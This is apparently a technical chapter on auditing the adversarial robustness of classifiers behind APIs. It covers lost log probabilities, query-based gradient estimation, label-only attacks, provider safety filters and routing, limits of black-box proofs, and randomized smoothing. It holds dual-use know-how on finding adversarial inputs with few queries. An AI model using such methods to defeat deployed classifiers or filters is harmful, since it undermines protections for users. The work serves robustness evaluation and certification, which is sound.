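Suppose a company puts the two-ReLU network from the previous section behind an API. An auditor sends the input $(1, 0.5)$ and receives the letter A. The reply does not include the scores, 1.5 and 0.5, or the weights used to calculate every bound in that section. The table lists what weight-based methods use and what an API returns instead.

| Quantity | What an API returns instead | What the auditor loses |
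|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model name | Interval bounds, linear relaxation, exact solvers, Lipschitz constants |
| Range of each layer's outputs | Nothing | The division of ReLUs into stable and unstable, and with it branch and bound |
| Activations | Nothing | Latent space attacks, mechanistic interpretability |
| Gradients | Nothing, though output scores allow an estimate | Projected gradient descent and other gradient-based attacks |
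| Scores for every class | A label or a text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few leading candidates | The margin, unless the leading candidates include the top two classes |

Without the weights, bound propagation cannot compute bounds for even the first layer. Attacks are easier to adapt to an API, because an auditor can estimate a gradient from output scores if the API returns them.

### Output probabilities in 2026

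Because of how a language model converts scores into probabilities, the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the two scores. An auditor can therefore calculate the margin exactly if the API returns the log probabilities of the two leading one-word answers. In 2026, the APIs for many leading models no longer return log probabilities.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request can include the settings for log probabilities only if the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none", so an auditor cannot get probabilities from either. The later models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject it, according to OpenAI's documentation on reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none"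 but reason by default, so the probabilities would describe a mode that many users never see. Even then, the API returns at most 20 candidates for each position in the text.

Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. An unidentified respondent on Google's forum replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describe the feature failing from one day to the next, which could stop an audit halfway. Anthropic offers an interface to its Claude models that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API, but a 2025 version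 of its documentation lists the log probability setting as ignored.

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. OpenAI does explain a related restriction. It shows only a summary of its models' raw reasoning, and in some cases, such as a switch to another model family, it also removes earlier reasoning from a conversation. It describes these removals as a safeguard against distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first one's outputs. The same motive is plausible for restricting probabilities, because an imitator can learn more from a list of probabilities than from a single chosen word. A developer could still give auditors more access than it gives the public.

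### Estimating a gradient from queries

Where scores are available, an auditor can estimate the gradient by finite differences. The method changes one input number by a small amount $h$, queries the model again and divides the change in the margin by $h$:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{m(x + h\,u_i) - m(x)}{h}$$

Here $u_i$ is a one-unit step in input $i$ alone. In the two-ReLU network at $(1, 0.5)$ with $h = 0.01$, moving $x_1$ leaves the margin at 1 and moving $x_2$ raises it to 1.02. Three queries give the estimate $(0, 2)$, which is exactly right. If the API returned only the label, all three replies would be A and the estimate would be zero. The estimate would also be zero with $h = 0.001$ and scores rounded to two decimal places, because rounding would hide the change in the margin.

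The number of queries needed to estimate a gradient grows with the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so estimating the gradient one number at a time takes 150,529 queries, and a search of 50 steps takes about 7.5 million. At ten queries a second, that is almost nine days for one image, and providers' rate limits may not allow even that rate. An auditor with the weights needs 50 backward passes for the same search, each requiring only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

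Random directions reduce the number of queries. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses SPSA, which moves all the input numbers at once, each up or down at random. It queries the model at that point and at the point with every move reversed, then estimates the gradient by dividing the difference in output by the change in each number. In the two-ReLU network, moving both numbers up gives the estimate $(2, 2)$, and moving $x_1$ up and $x_2$ down gives $(-2, 2)$. Both estimates have the wrong value for $x_1$, but their average is the true gradient. In an image, each estimate mixes the effects of thousands of pixels, and the resulting errors cancel only over many random directions. Uesato and colleagues still describe gradient-free search as orders of magnitude less efficient than search with gradients.

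Some attacks need only the label that the model returns. Boundary Attack used about a million queries per image, according to *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021). Later methods needed tens of thousands, then a few thousand, and two of them, SurFree and RayS, needed fewer than a thousand. The figure of 7.5 million is therefore the number of queries needed to imitate a gradient-based attack step by step, and an auditor can often find a failure with far fewer.

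None of this restores the proofs, because a gradient describes the margin only near one point, and a finite number of queries cannot bound the margin elsewhere without further assumptions.

### Why text is harder

Finite differences need inputs that can change by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can but a word can't. An auditor with the weights can instead take the gradient with respect to the embeddings. One backward pass then gives a rough estimate of how every possible one-word replacement would affect the output, and the auditor runs the model on the most promising ones.

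An API that accepts only text gives no access to the embeddings, so testing each replacement takes a query. For a message of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token and about 475 billion ways to replace two. The result for one replacement may reveal little about the next, because the vocabulary has no order in which neighbouring entries behave alike.

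The auditor also has to decide what counts as a change in the output, because two replies can differ in wording and give the same answer. If that decision is a plain yes or no, most replacements produce the same verdict, and the auditor can't tell which of them came closest to changing it.

### When gradients mislead

White-box access does not guarantee a better attack. Some defences leave a model's failures in place and remove only the gradients an attacker would use to find them. This is called gradient masking. For example, rounding a network's scores to whole numbers makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, but the network still makes most of the same mistakes.

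In 2018 Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to test two defences of this kind. One compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step that has no usable gradient. This defence kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, against adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. SPSA queried the whole system, including the compression, and reduced the accuracy to zero. The other defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move each image closer to what the classifier had seen in training. SPSA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to about 10%, with changes of up to 8 steps. SPSA needed the models' scores, so it would not work without modification on an API that returns only text.

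The same paper shows a case where gradients can be trusted. A network trained on adversarial images kept 47% accuracy against projected gradient descent and 51% against SPSA. For only 0.2% of the images, SPSA found a failure that the gradient attack had missed.

In 2021, Maho and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers under one white-box and one black-box attack. They measured the average change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, that cut a model's accuracy in half. Under the white-box attack, this was 0.19 for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 0.12 for the newer SEResNeXt50. Under the black-box attack, AlexNet was the less robust of the two, at 2.17 compared with 5.01. Maho and colleagues report a negative correlation between the two kinds of robustness, but the rank correlation across all 16 models in their table is about 0.14, so the two rankings look unrelated. They also give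 two contradictory explanations. In one, black-box robustness reflects the shape of the borders between classes and white-box robustness reflects the distance to those borders. In the other, the roles are swapped.

On average, the black-box attack needed changes about 20 times as large as the white-box attack did. An auditor who relied on the black-box attack alone would have greatly overestimated how much change these models could withstand.

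Evaluators have since tended to combine white-box and query-based attacks. By 2021 RobustBench, a public benchmark of defences, used three white-box attacks and one query-based attack. Casper and colleagues' 2024 list of audit techniques also includes hybrid attacks. For small networks, the verifiers described in the previous section avoid the problem, because a sound lower bound on the margin holds whether or not the gradient helps an attacker.

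### Certifying a surrogate model

An auditor who cannot get the weights might train a surrogate model on the API's answers and certify that instead. Let $m_g$ be the surrogate's margin and $m_f$ the hidden model's margin for the same class, and suppose that a verifier proves $m_g(x') \geq \mu$ throughout the perturbation set, for some positive $\mu$. The hidden model's prediction then holds as well if

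$$|m_f(x') - m_g(x')| < \mu \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

A larger difference is harmless where the hidden model has the higher margin, but the auditor would have to know that it does. Either way, the auditor needs a fact about every input in the set, which is the kind of fact the auditor would have used the hidden weights to establish.

Agreement on sampled inputs is a poor substitute. Take the two-ReLU network as the surrogate, at $(1, 0.5)$ with changes of up to 0.3, where $\mu = 0.4$. Suppose the hidden model has one extra neuron, so that

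$$m_f = m_g - 10\max(0,\ x_1 - x_2 - 1)$$

The extra neuron outputs zero on 98.6% of the square, so the two models' outputs are identical there. At the corner $(1.3, 0.2)$, it lowers the margin from 0.4 to $-0.6$, and the hidden model answers B. The two models give different answers on only 0.4% of the square, so 100 random queries would miss the failure about two times in three. When a model has more inputs, random queries can miss a failure almost every time, as they would for the toy image classifier in the first section.

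Testing with a surrogate can make a system look more robust than it is, even when the surrogate shares weights with the hidden model. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that used one neural network to clean images before another classified them. Its designers had used the classifier itself as the surrogate, attacking it without the cleaning network and passing the resulting images to the full system. In a repeat of that test, the system kept 75% accuracy. When Uesato's team took gradients through both networks together, its accuracy fell to zero.

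Surrogates remain useful for attacks, because one query is enough to check whether a failure found on the surrogate also occurs in the real model. They can also help train the denoisers that some smoothing methods use.

### Filters, routing, versions and randomness

So far we have assumed that the hidden model is a fixed function of its input. A commercial API's reply can also depend on chance, who is asking, and when they ask.

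An auditor who tests a model through an API may also be testing the provider's filters. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is writing, and that can block the output or pause it for several seconds. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study such filters separately from the model. A harmless reply may mean that the model is robust or that a filter caught what it wrote. Some providers make these cases easier to tell apart. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier's refusal carries its own label and names the policy area. But Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* also mentions taking "account trust signals" into consideration, so an auditor's account could be treated differently from a customer's.

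According to the same help page, some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model instead of being blocked. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has added an option to its evaluation software to send a request to a second Claude model when a classifier declines it. Evaluators who turn this on have to record which model gave each answer so they can separate the two models' results.

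Companies that resell access to other developers' models may not provide the model they advertise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by collecting obscure factual questions to which the genuine model always gives the same answer, even a wrong one, and counting how often the reseller's model disagrees. In controlled tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 plausible substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself. In the field, 7 of 28 resold models were inconsistent with the originals. This is strong reason to suspect substitution, though a reseller could in principle have altered the model's behaviour without replacing it. The finding does not apply to the developers' own APIs, which served as the reference.

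Developers also change which model a name refers to. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 24 June 2026 the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", so the same request could get a different answer the next day. Names that include a date are safer for an audit, but developers eventually retire old models, and after that no outsider can repeat the test. Filters can also change separately from the model. Anthropic says it updated a biology classifier for its Fable models on 6 August 2026, and an auditor who noted only the model's name would have missed the change.

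A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Developers used to offer a temperature setting that could reduce this randomness, but OpenAI tells users to remove it, along with the log probabilities, when a GPT-6 model is reasoning. The auditor then has to estimate how likely each answer is by repeating the query. Distinguishing a probability of 0.50 from 0.51 by two standard errors takes about 20,000 repetitions per input, so a single finite-difference gradient for the 224 by 224 image would take about three billion queries. Randomness also makes label-only attacks harder, and the black-box test by Maho and colleagues requires a deterministic model.

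### Certified parts and an uncertified whole

A system behind an API might not be robust even if the developer supplied a certificate for each model in it. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove this for cascades in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. A cascade tries several classifiers in a fixed order, each with its own sound verifier, and returns the first answer that a verifier certifies. If no answer is certified, it returns the last classifier's answer without a certificate.

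Their counterexample needs only two classifiers on a number line, with a perturbation set that contains every point within a distance of 1. The first classifier outputs A below 0 and B above it. The second outputs A everywhere below 10. The input 0.5 is too close to the first classifier's boundary to be certified, so the cascade returns the second classifier's certified A. The input 1.2 is far enough from that boundary, so the cascade returns the first classifier's certified B. The two inputs are only 0.7 apart, so the cascade's certificate at 0.5 is false, even though each verifier's result was correct for its own classifier.

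The problem also appears in trained networks. Mangal and colleagues attacked existing cascades for handwritten digits and small photographs. In the worst cases, 88% of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified could each be altered to change its answer, and accuracy under attack fell to 11%, compared with the 97% claimed for the cascade. Almost every cascade was less robust than its best single member. They also propose a weighted vote among the classifiers, with its own certification rule, and prove that this combination is sound.

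An API may filter requests or route some of them to another model. Certificates for the individual models do not cover cases where two nearby inputs go to different models. To certify the whole system, a verifier would have to prove that the filters and the router make the same choice throughout the perturbation set, and that the chosen model's answer stays constant there.

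## What a finite number of queries can prove

Suppose an API serves one fixed model, without filters, and always returns the same label for the same input. One query can then refute a claim of robustness, but queries alone can't prove it, however many the auditor makes. If a million altered versions of the panda photograph are all labeled "panda", another model could return the same million labels and still label an untested image "gibbon". The auditor's records would be identical for both models, so they can't show which one is behind the API. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats white-box access as the limit of black-box access when the number of queries approaches infinity. With a finite number of queries, a proof of robustness needs some assumption about the model that rules out such alternatives.

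### Certification with a label query oracle

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) works out which assumptions are enough for classifiers with two labels. The auditor has a label query oracle, which returns only the model's label $h(x)$ for any input $x$. The auditor knows that $h$ belongs to some class $H$ of classifiers but not which member it is. The aim is to estimate the robust loss $L(h)$, which is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer on an input drawn from the users' distribution $P$ or on some altered version of that input.

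A class is certifiable for a given kind of perturbation set if some query algorithm produces an estimate $\hat{L}$ with

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat{L} - L(h)| < \alpha\,\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

for every $h$ in $H$ and every $P$. The accuracy $\alpha$ and the error probability $\delta$ must fix the number of sampled inputs and the number of queries in advance, so the budget cannot grow to suit a difficult model.

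This definition concerns a whole population of inputs, while each certificate in earlier sections concerns a single input. The two are linked by the witness set, a list of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in $H$, whether the answer changes anywhere in the perturbation set of $x$. If the list is finite, the auditor can query every point on it and either certify $x$ or prove that $x$ is not robust. The auditor then faces sampling error only when generalizing from the sampled inputs to all of $P$.

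### Diamonds, discs and single points

A half-plane classifier divides the plane with a straight line and gives each side one label. If the perturbation set is a diamond containing all points whose horizontal and vertical distances from $x$ add up to at most 1, four queries at the corners show whether the label changes anywhere in it. If all four corners get the same label, they lie on the same side of the line, and so does the rest of the diamond, including $x$. If two corners get different labels, at least one differs from the label of $x$. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 sampled inputs are enough to estimate the robust loss to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Each input needs a fifth query, at $x$ itself, to compare its label with the correct one, so the audit takes 3,690 queries.

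Corner queries also work for some networks. The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections answers A exactly where $x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 0$. This region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. At $(1, 0.5)$ with $e = 0.45$, all four corners of the square get A. An auditor who knew that A's region was convex could therefore use four queries to certify a prediction that linear relaxation failed to certify from the weights. But the auditor can't tell from the answers alone that the region is convex. A few more ReLUs could cut a hole in it inside the square without changing the answer at any corner.

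For a disc of radius 1, no finite list of query points is enough to determine whether the boundary line cuts the disc, even for half-planes. The line can slice a sliver off the disc anywhere along its edge, and a thin enough sliver fits between the queried points. Querying outside the disc to locate the line doesn't help. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this by moving to a second plane, in which every possible line becomes a point. Lines that miss the disc become points inside a circle, and lines that cut it become points outside. Each query becomes a line in the second plane, and its answer shows on which side of that line the point representing the hidden boundary lies. However many lines the auditor draws, the circle runs through at least one of the cells between them. If the answers all point to such a cell, the auditor can't tell whether the hidden boundary cuts the disc or misses it.

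The proof covers only auditors who make no random choices, but randomness doesn't seem to help. Suppose someone picks the line's direction at random and places the line just inside or just outside the edge. A fixed number of queries will almost always miss the narrow strip where the two cases differ.

Allowing a tolerance $g$ makes the problem solvable. The auditor must still report failures within radius 1 and must not report any for an input that is robust out to $1 + g$, but may give either verdict in between. A regular polygon with its $n$ corners at distance $1 + g$ contains the whole disc of radius 1 if

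$$(1 + g)\cos(\pi / n) \geq 1$$

If all the corners get the same label, the polygon lies on one side of the line, and so does the disc inside it. If the labels differ, the label changes somewhere within distance $1 + g$ of the input. This test takes 8 queries per input for $g = 0.1$, 23 for $g = 0.01$ and 71 for $g = 0.001$. The number grows roughly as $\pi/\sqrt{2g}$, so a tolerance 100 times smaller requires about ten times as many queries. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses the same kind of tolerance for training robust classifiers.

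Even with tolerance, an auditor cannot certify every class with a finite number of queries. One such class contains the functions that give the label 1 to a single point $p$ and 0 to all others. After any finite number of queries that all return 0, $p$ may be an untried point inside the disc, or it may lie far beyond $1 + g$. Half-planes can be certified because any half-plane that reaches the disc contains a corner of the polygon. Yet the single-point functions are the simpler class by VC-dimension, a standard measure of complexity, with a value of 1 compared with 3 for half-planes in the plane. The failing regions of a real network are usually larger than a single point, but labels alone cannot establish a minimum size.

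### Why random queries miss failures

In the plane, an auditor might query random points in the disc instead of using the polygon. If a line cuts the disc at half its radius, about 20% of the area lies beyond the line, so a few dozen queries will almost certainly find a failure. The same calculation gives a very different result for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers.

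Let the perturbation set be a ball of radius 1 around the origin in $d$ dimensions, and let the model fail wherever the first coordinate $z_1$ is at least $t$. For any failing point $z$, the squared distance to the point $c = (t, 0, \dots, 0)$ is

$$\|z - c\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2t z_1 + t^2 \ \leq\ 1 - 2t^2 + t^2 = 1 - t^2$$

All the failures therefore fit inside a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1 - t^2}$ centred at $c$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the failing share of the original ball is at most

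$$(1 - t^2)^{d/2}$$

With $t = 0.5$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this is $0.75^{1536}$, which is below $10^{-191}$. A billion random queries would find a failure with probability below $10^{-182}$, even though a change of half the permitted size in the right direction reaches the boundary.

Restricting the queries to changes of the full permitted size makes little difference. A lemma in *Testing thresholds for high-dimensional sparse random geometric graphs* (2021) implies that the failing share of the sphere's surface is below $10^{-166}$. Random queries start to find failures only when the boundary is very close. If it is a twentieth of the radius away, about 0.3% of the ball fails, and a thousand queries would usually find at least one failure.

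The witness sets also grow. A diamond in 3,072 dimensions has 6,144 corners, which is still manageable. But if each pixel value can change independently by up to some $\epsilon$, the perturbation set is a box with $2^{3072}$ corners, a number with 925 digits. For a ball, the equivalent of the polygon would need more than $10^{550}$ corners at a 10% tolerance, by the same bound on the sphere. Knowing that the boundary is flat would let an auditor locate it with about 92,000 queries instead, by repeated halving along 3,072 lines at 30 halvings each.

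Choosing each query based on earlier answers helps only if the failures follow a pattern that the auditor can exploit. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) constructs a case with no such pattern. A hash function, a rule whose output looks random, decides which inputs fail, and each input fails with probability $p$. Earlier safe answers don't help the auditor locate failures, so each new query still hits one with probability $p$, and $m$ queries find one with probability at most $mp$. The result matters little to an auditor who wants only the failure rate, because the unavoidable error it establishes is at most $p/4$. It matters much more for a claim about every input, which a single undetected failure makes false.

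### Assumptions that would restore a proof

A known Lipschitz constant for the margin would be enough if the API also returned scores. For the two-ReLU network the constant is 2. One query at $(1, 0.5)$ returns a margin of 1, so the margin anywhere within 0.3 of that point is at least $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, which equals the exact minimum computed from the weights by splitting. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves that checking a sufficiently fine grid of inputs is enough when one query is not.

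Even when the Lipschitz constant is known, the number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) restates a lower bound for finding the maximum of a Lipschitz function: with $n$ queries in $d$ dimensions, the best guaranteed error shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many queries. The paper describes the bound as having limited practical relevance because the functions used to prove it are almost flat apart from a spike, and *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) makes the same point. Discounting such functions is reasonable in ordinary optimization, but in a security audit the spike is a failure that an attacker may be looking for.

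An outside auditor usually cannot verify the constant, since calculating it requires the weights. Estimating it from samples is unsafe because the estimate can be too low. CLEVER, a robustness score, estimates the constant from the size of the gradient at random points. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that the resulting radius can be too large, so it is not a lower bound on the change needed to fool the model. Sampling can fail in the same way on the previous section's hidden model with one extra neuron. Its constant is 2 on 98.6% of the square but 22 in the remaining corner. An auditor who sampled only the larger part would certify the prediction for every $e$ below 0.5, but the model fails at 0.3.

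Knowing the model's class would also be enough, as it is for half-planes, but only if the class restricts what the model can do at untried inputs. A provider's statement that it uses a large neural network hardly restricts this. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proves a related result about fairness audits in which a platform may manipulate its answers. If the platform's models can fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries beats random sampling when estimating properties such as demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The theorem doesn't cover robustness, but knowing that a class can fit any data doesn't help there either, because such a class always contains a model that matches every recorded answer and fails at another input.

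If the perturbation set is finite, the auditor can try every input in it. If six words in a film review have four possible replacements each, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ versions, and at ten queries a second the audit takes 26 minutes. The median review that Jia and colleagues tested had $10^{31}$ versions, too many to try. That the set is finite is the only assumption here that an outsider can verify, because the auditor defines the set.

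Exhaustive testing still depends on the API returning the deployed model's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that a provider may need to change only a few answers to pass a fairness audit. The auditor can mix in canaries, queries set aside to check the provider's answers, but according to the paper, using more of them is often impractical or too costly. A robustness audit is even easier to cheat, because changing a single answer can hide the only failure the auditor would have found.

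### Provable counterexamples

Some recent work aims to guarantee the opposite finding, that a model is not robust. This guarantee is closely tied to certification. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that if an attack chooses all its queries in advance and finds a failure whenever one exists, those queries form a witness set. If the attack finds nothing, the model is robust on the inputs tested.

*Contract And Conquer*, by Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), comes with a guarantee of success for attacks on image classifiers, but under assumptions that prevent an auditor from reading a failed attack this way. The method trains a surrogate on the hidden model's answers, finds an altered image that fools the surrogate, and tries that image on the hidden model. If it doesn't work, the method adds the answer to the surrogate's training data and repeats the process in a smaller region. Under three assumptions,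 it must find an image that fools the hidden model within a fixed number of rounds:

- The surrogate reproduces every recorded answer, with its top score ahead of the next by more than some fixed amount $2\kappa$.
- No score of the surrogate changes by more than $\gamma$ times the largest change to any pixel.
- The attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round.

As the region shrinks, each new image lies closer to the one before it. Once their distance is below $\kappa/\gamma$, no score can differ by as much as $\kappa$ between them, so the surrogate must give both the same label. The new image fools the surrogate, so this label is not the original one. The surrogate matches the hidden model's recorded answer on the previous image, so the hidden model also gave that image a label other than the original, which makes it a counterexample.

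The last assumption matters most, and it must eventually fail if the hidden model is robust. Every recorded answer in the region would then be the original label, and by the same argument, the surrogate eventually could not be fooled. If the attack on the surrogate fails, the auditor doesn't know whether the hidden model is robust or the attack was too weak. Chistyakova and Pautov leave reducing this assumption's influence to future work.

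In experiments with budgets of 300 to 500 queries per image, the method fooled two kinds of classifier on all 100 test images from each of two datasets. Some attacks without a guarantee also succeeded every time in several of these tests, but usually made larger changes to individual pixels. For one classifier of ImageNet photographs, the method's largest pixel change per image averaged 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers changes only up to the starting limit of 0.125, so it seems not to cover some of these images. The classifier's answer still changes at the distances measured, whether or not the three assumptions hold.

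## Certifying a smoothed version of an API model

Randomized smoothing certifies a wrapper around the API model rather than the model itself. The wrapper makes many noisy copies of an image, sends them to the API and returns the most common label. A failure at a single untested point can't change the result, because a noisy copy almost never matches that point exactly. Queries alone can therefore show that the wrapper's label stays the same within some distance of the image.

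### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the procedure that most later work uses. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for every number in the image, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. To certify one image, the auditor does the following:

1. Send a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common label.
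2. Send $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on the label's probability under noise. The bound may be too high with probability at most $\alpha$.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label may owe its first win partly to luck, and reusing those votes would overstate its probability. The certified radius is

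$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.933)$ is about 1.5, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.5 with probability 0.933. The probabilities of the other labels sum to at most $1 - p_A$, so the auditor can set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, which reduces the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

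This example uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, and assumes that all $n$ copies receive the same label. If a label's probability were below $\alpha^{1/n}$, all $n$ copies would receive it with probability below $\alpha$, so $p_A = \alpha^{1/n}$. With 100 copies this is 0.933, and the radius is 0.375. The table shows how slowly the radius grows as copies are added. It leaves out the few queries in step 1.

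| Copies per image, all agreeing | $p_A$ | Radius | Queries for 1,000 images | Time at ten queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.375 | 100,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 | 1 million | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 | 10 million | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 | 100 million | 116 days |

Disagreement among the copies can reduce the radius more than a small sample does. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, $p_A$ is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.32, which is smaller than the radius from 100 unanimous copies.

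The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. A radius of 0.375 lets a single colour value change by 95 brightness steps out of 255. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, the same distance changes each value by only a quarter of a step. Covering every image in which each value changes by up to one step would take a radius of about 1.52, which even the last row of the table does not reach.

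### Why it works for any classifier

Moving the input by some change $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, and for a small $\delta$ the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The auditor knows only that the API gives the winning label to a share $p_A$ of the old cloud. The worst classifier consistent with that fact puts all its other answers where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise, this region is everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. In that worst case the label's probability after the move is

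$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p_A = 0.933$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the boundary lies 1.5 standard deviations from the image. A change of size 0.2 moves the image at most 0.8 standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the label's probability is still at least $\Phi(0.7)$, or 76%. This lower bound falls to one half at a distance of 0.375, which is the certified radius.

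Smoothing also gives the right answer for the toy image classifier from the first section. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise shifts the margin of 10 by a random amount with standard deviation 25, so the predicted class gets only about 65.5% of the votes. The formula then gives a radius of 0.1, the exact distance to the classifier's boundary. The random trials in that section would miss the classifier's failures because their noise was far too weak to reach this boundary.

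The noise also supplies a Lipschitz constant, which an outside auditor could not otherwise verify. Cohen and colleagues note a later result that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's probability under noise changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the underlying classifier. They also prove that no one can certify a larger radius than theirs from the label probabilities alone, so a larger radius requires different noise or more information about the model.

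### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the wrapper. Suppose an API labels every image "panda" except for one photograph of a panda, which it labels "gibbon". The API will label all 100,000 noisy copies of that photograph "panda", so the auditor can certify the wrapper's answer within a radius of 0.95. A user who sends the original photograph directly to the API will still get "gibbon".

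The method is most useful to a company that builds a product on someone else's API, because the company can run the wrapper itself and an auditor can then certify the system its customers use. If only the auditor runs the wrapper, the certificate applies to a system that no customer uses.

Running the wrapper also means paying for many API calls per answer, though far fewer than certification needs. The ImageNet wrapper that Cohen and colleagues tested abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies per prediction, because the vote was too close, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make an abstention likely by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where the winner has barely more than half the probability. Apart from the stated chance of error, the certificate rules out a different answer there, but not an abstention.

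The error probability applies to each image separately. At $\alpha = 0.001$, an auditor who certifies 1,000 images will issue at most one false certificate on average.

### Reducing the cost of certification

At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand images, the 100 million queries in the table would cost $100,000. An auditor with a local copy of the model has no per-image fee but needs to supply the computing time. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images, with 100,000 copies each, at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

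Methods that cut this cost may not suit an API auditor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly a tenfold speed-up. The method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the model, which normally requires gradients to compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the certificate with a proxy that takes less computation. Its guarantee limits how often, on average over inputs, the proxy accepts an answer that an attacker has changed. That may suit a company monitoring all its traffic, but it doesn't certify any particular image.

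The easiest way to use fewer copies is to certify a smaller radius. A few hundred copies are enough to certify distances up to 0.3 when the votes are nearly unanimous.

### Removing the noise before the API sees it

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so their votes are spread across labels and the wrapper certifies little. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, which someone who can only send queries cannot do. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The wrapper adds noise, the denoiser removes as much as it can, and the classifier labels the result. The certificate stays valid because the formula holds for any classifier, including a denoiser combined with an API.

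Salman and colleagues got better results than restoration alone by also training their denoiser so that the classifier gives the cleaned image the same label as the original. This training uses the classifier's gradients, so they used surrogate models when only queries were available. A poor surrogate makes fewer images certifiable, but it cannot make a certificate false, because certificates are based on the real classifier's predictions.

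In the main ImageNet test, the wrapper without a denoiser had a certified accuracy of 4% at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the wrapper classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. A denoiser trained on surrogates raised it to 31%, and one trained with the classifier's own gradients raised it to 33%. White-box access therefore added little on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the denoiser trained on surrogates reached 20% and the one trained with the classifier's gradients reached 41%.

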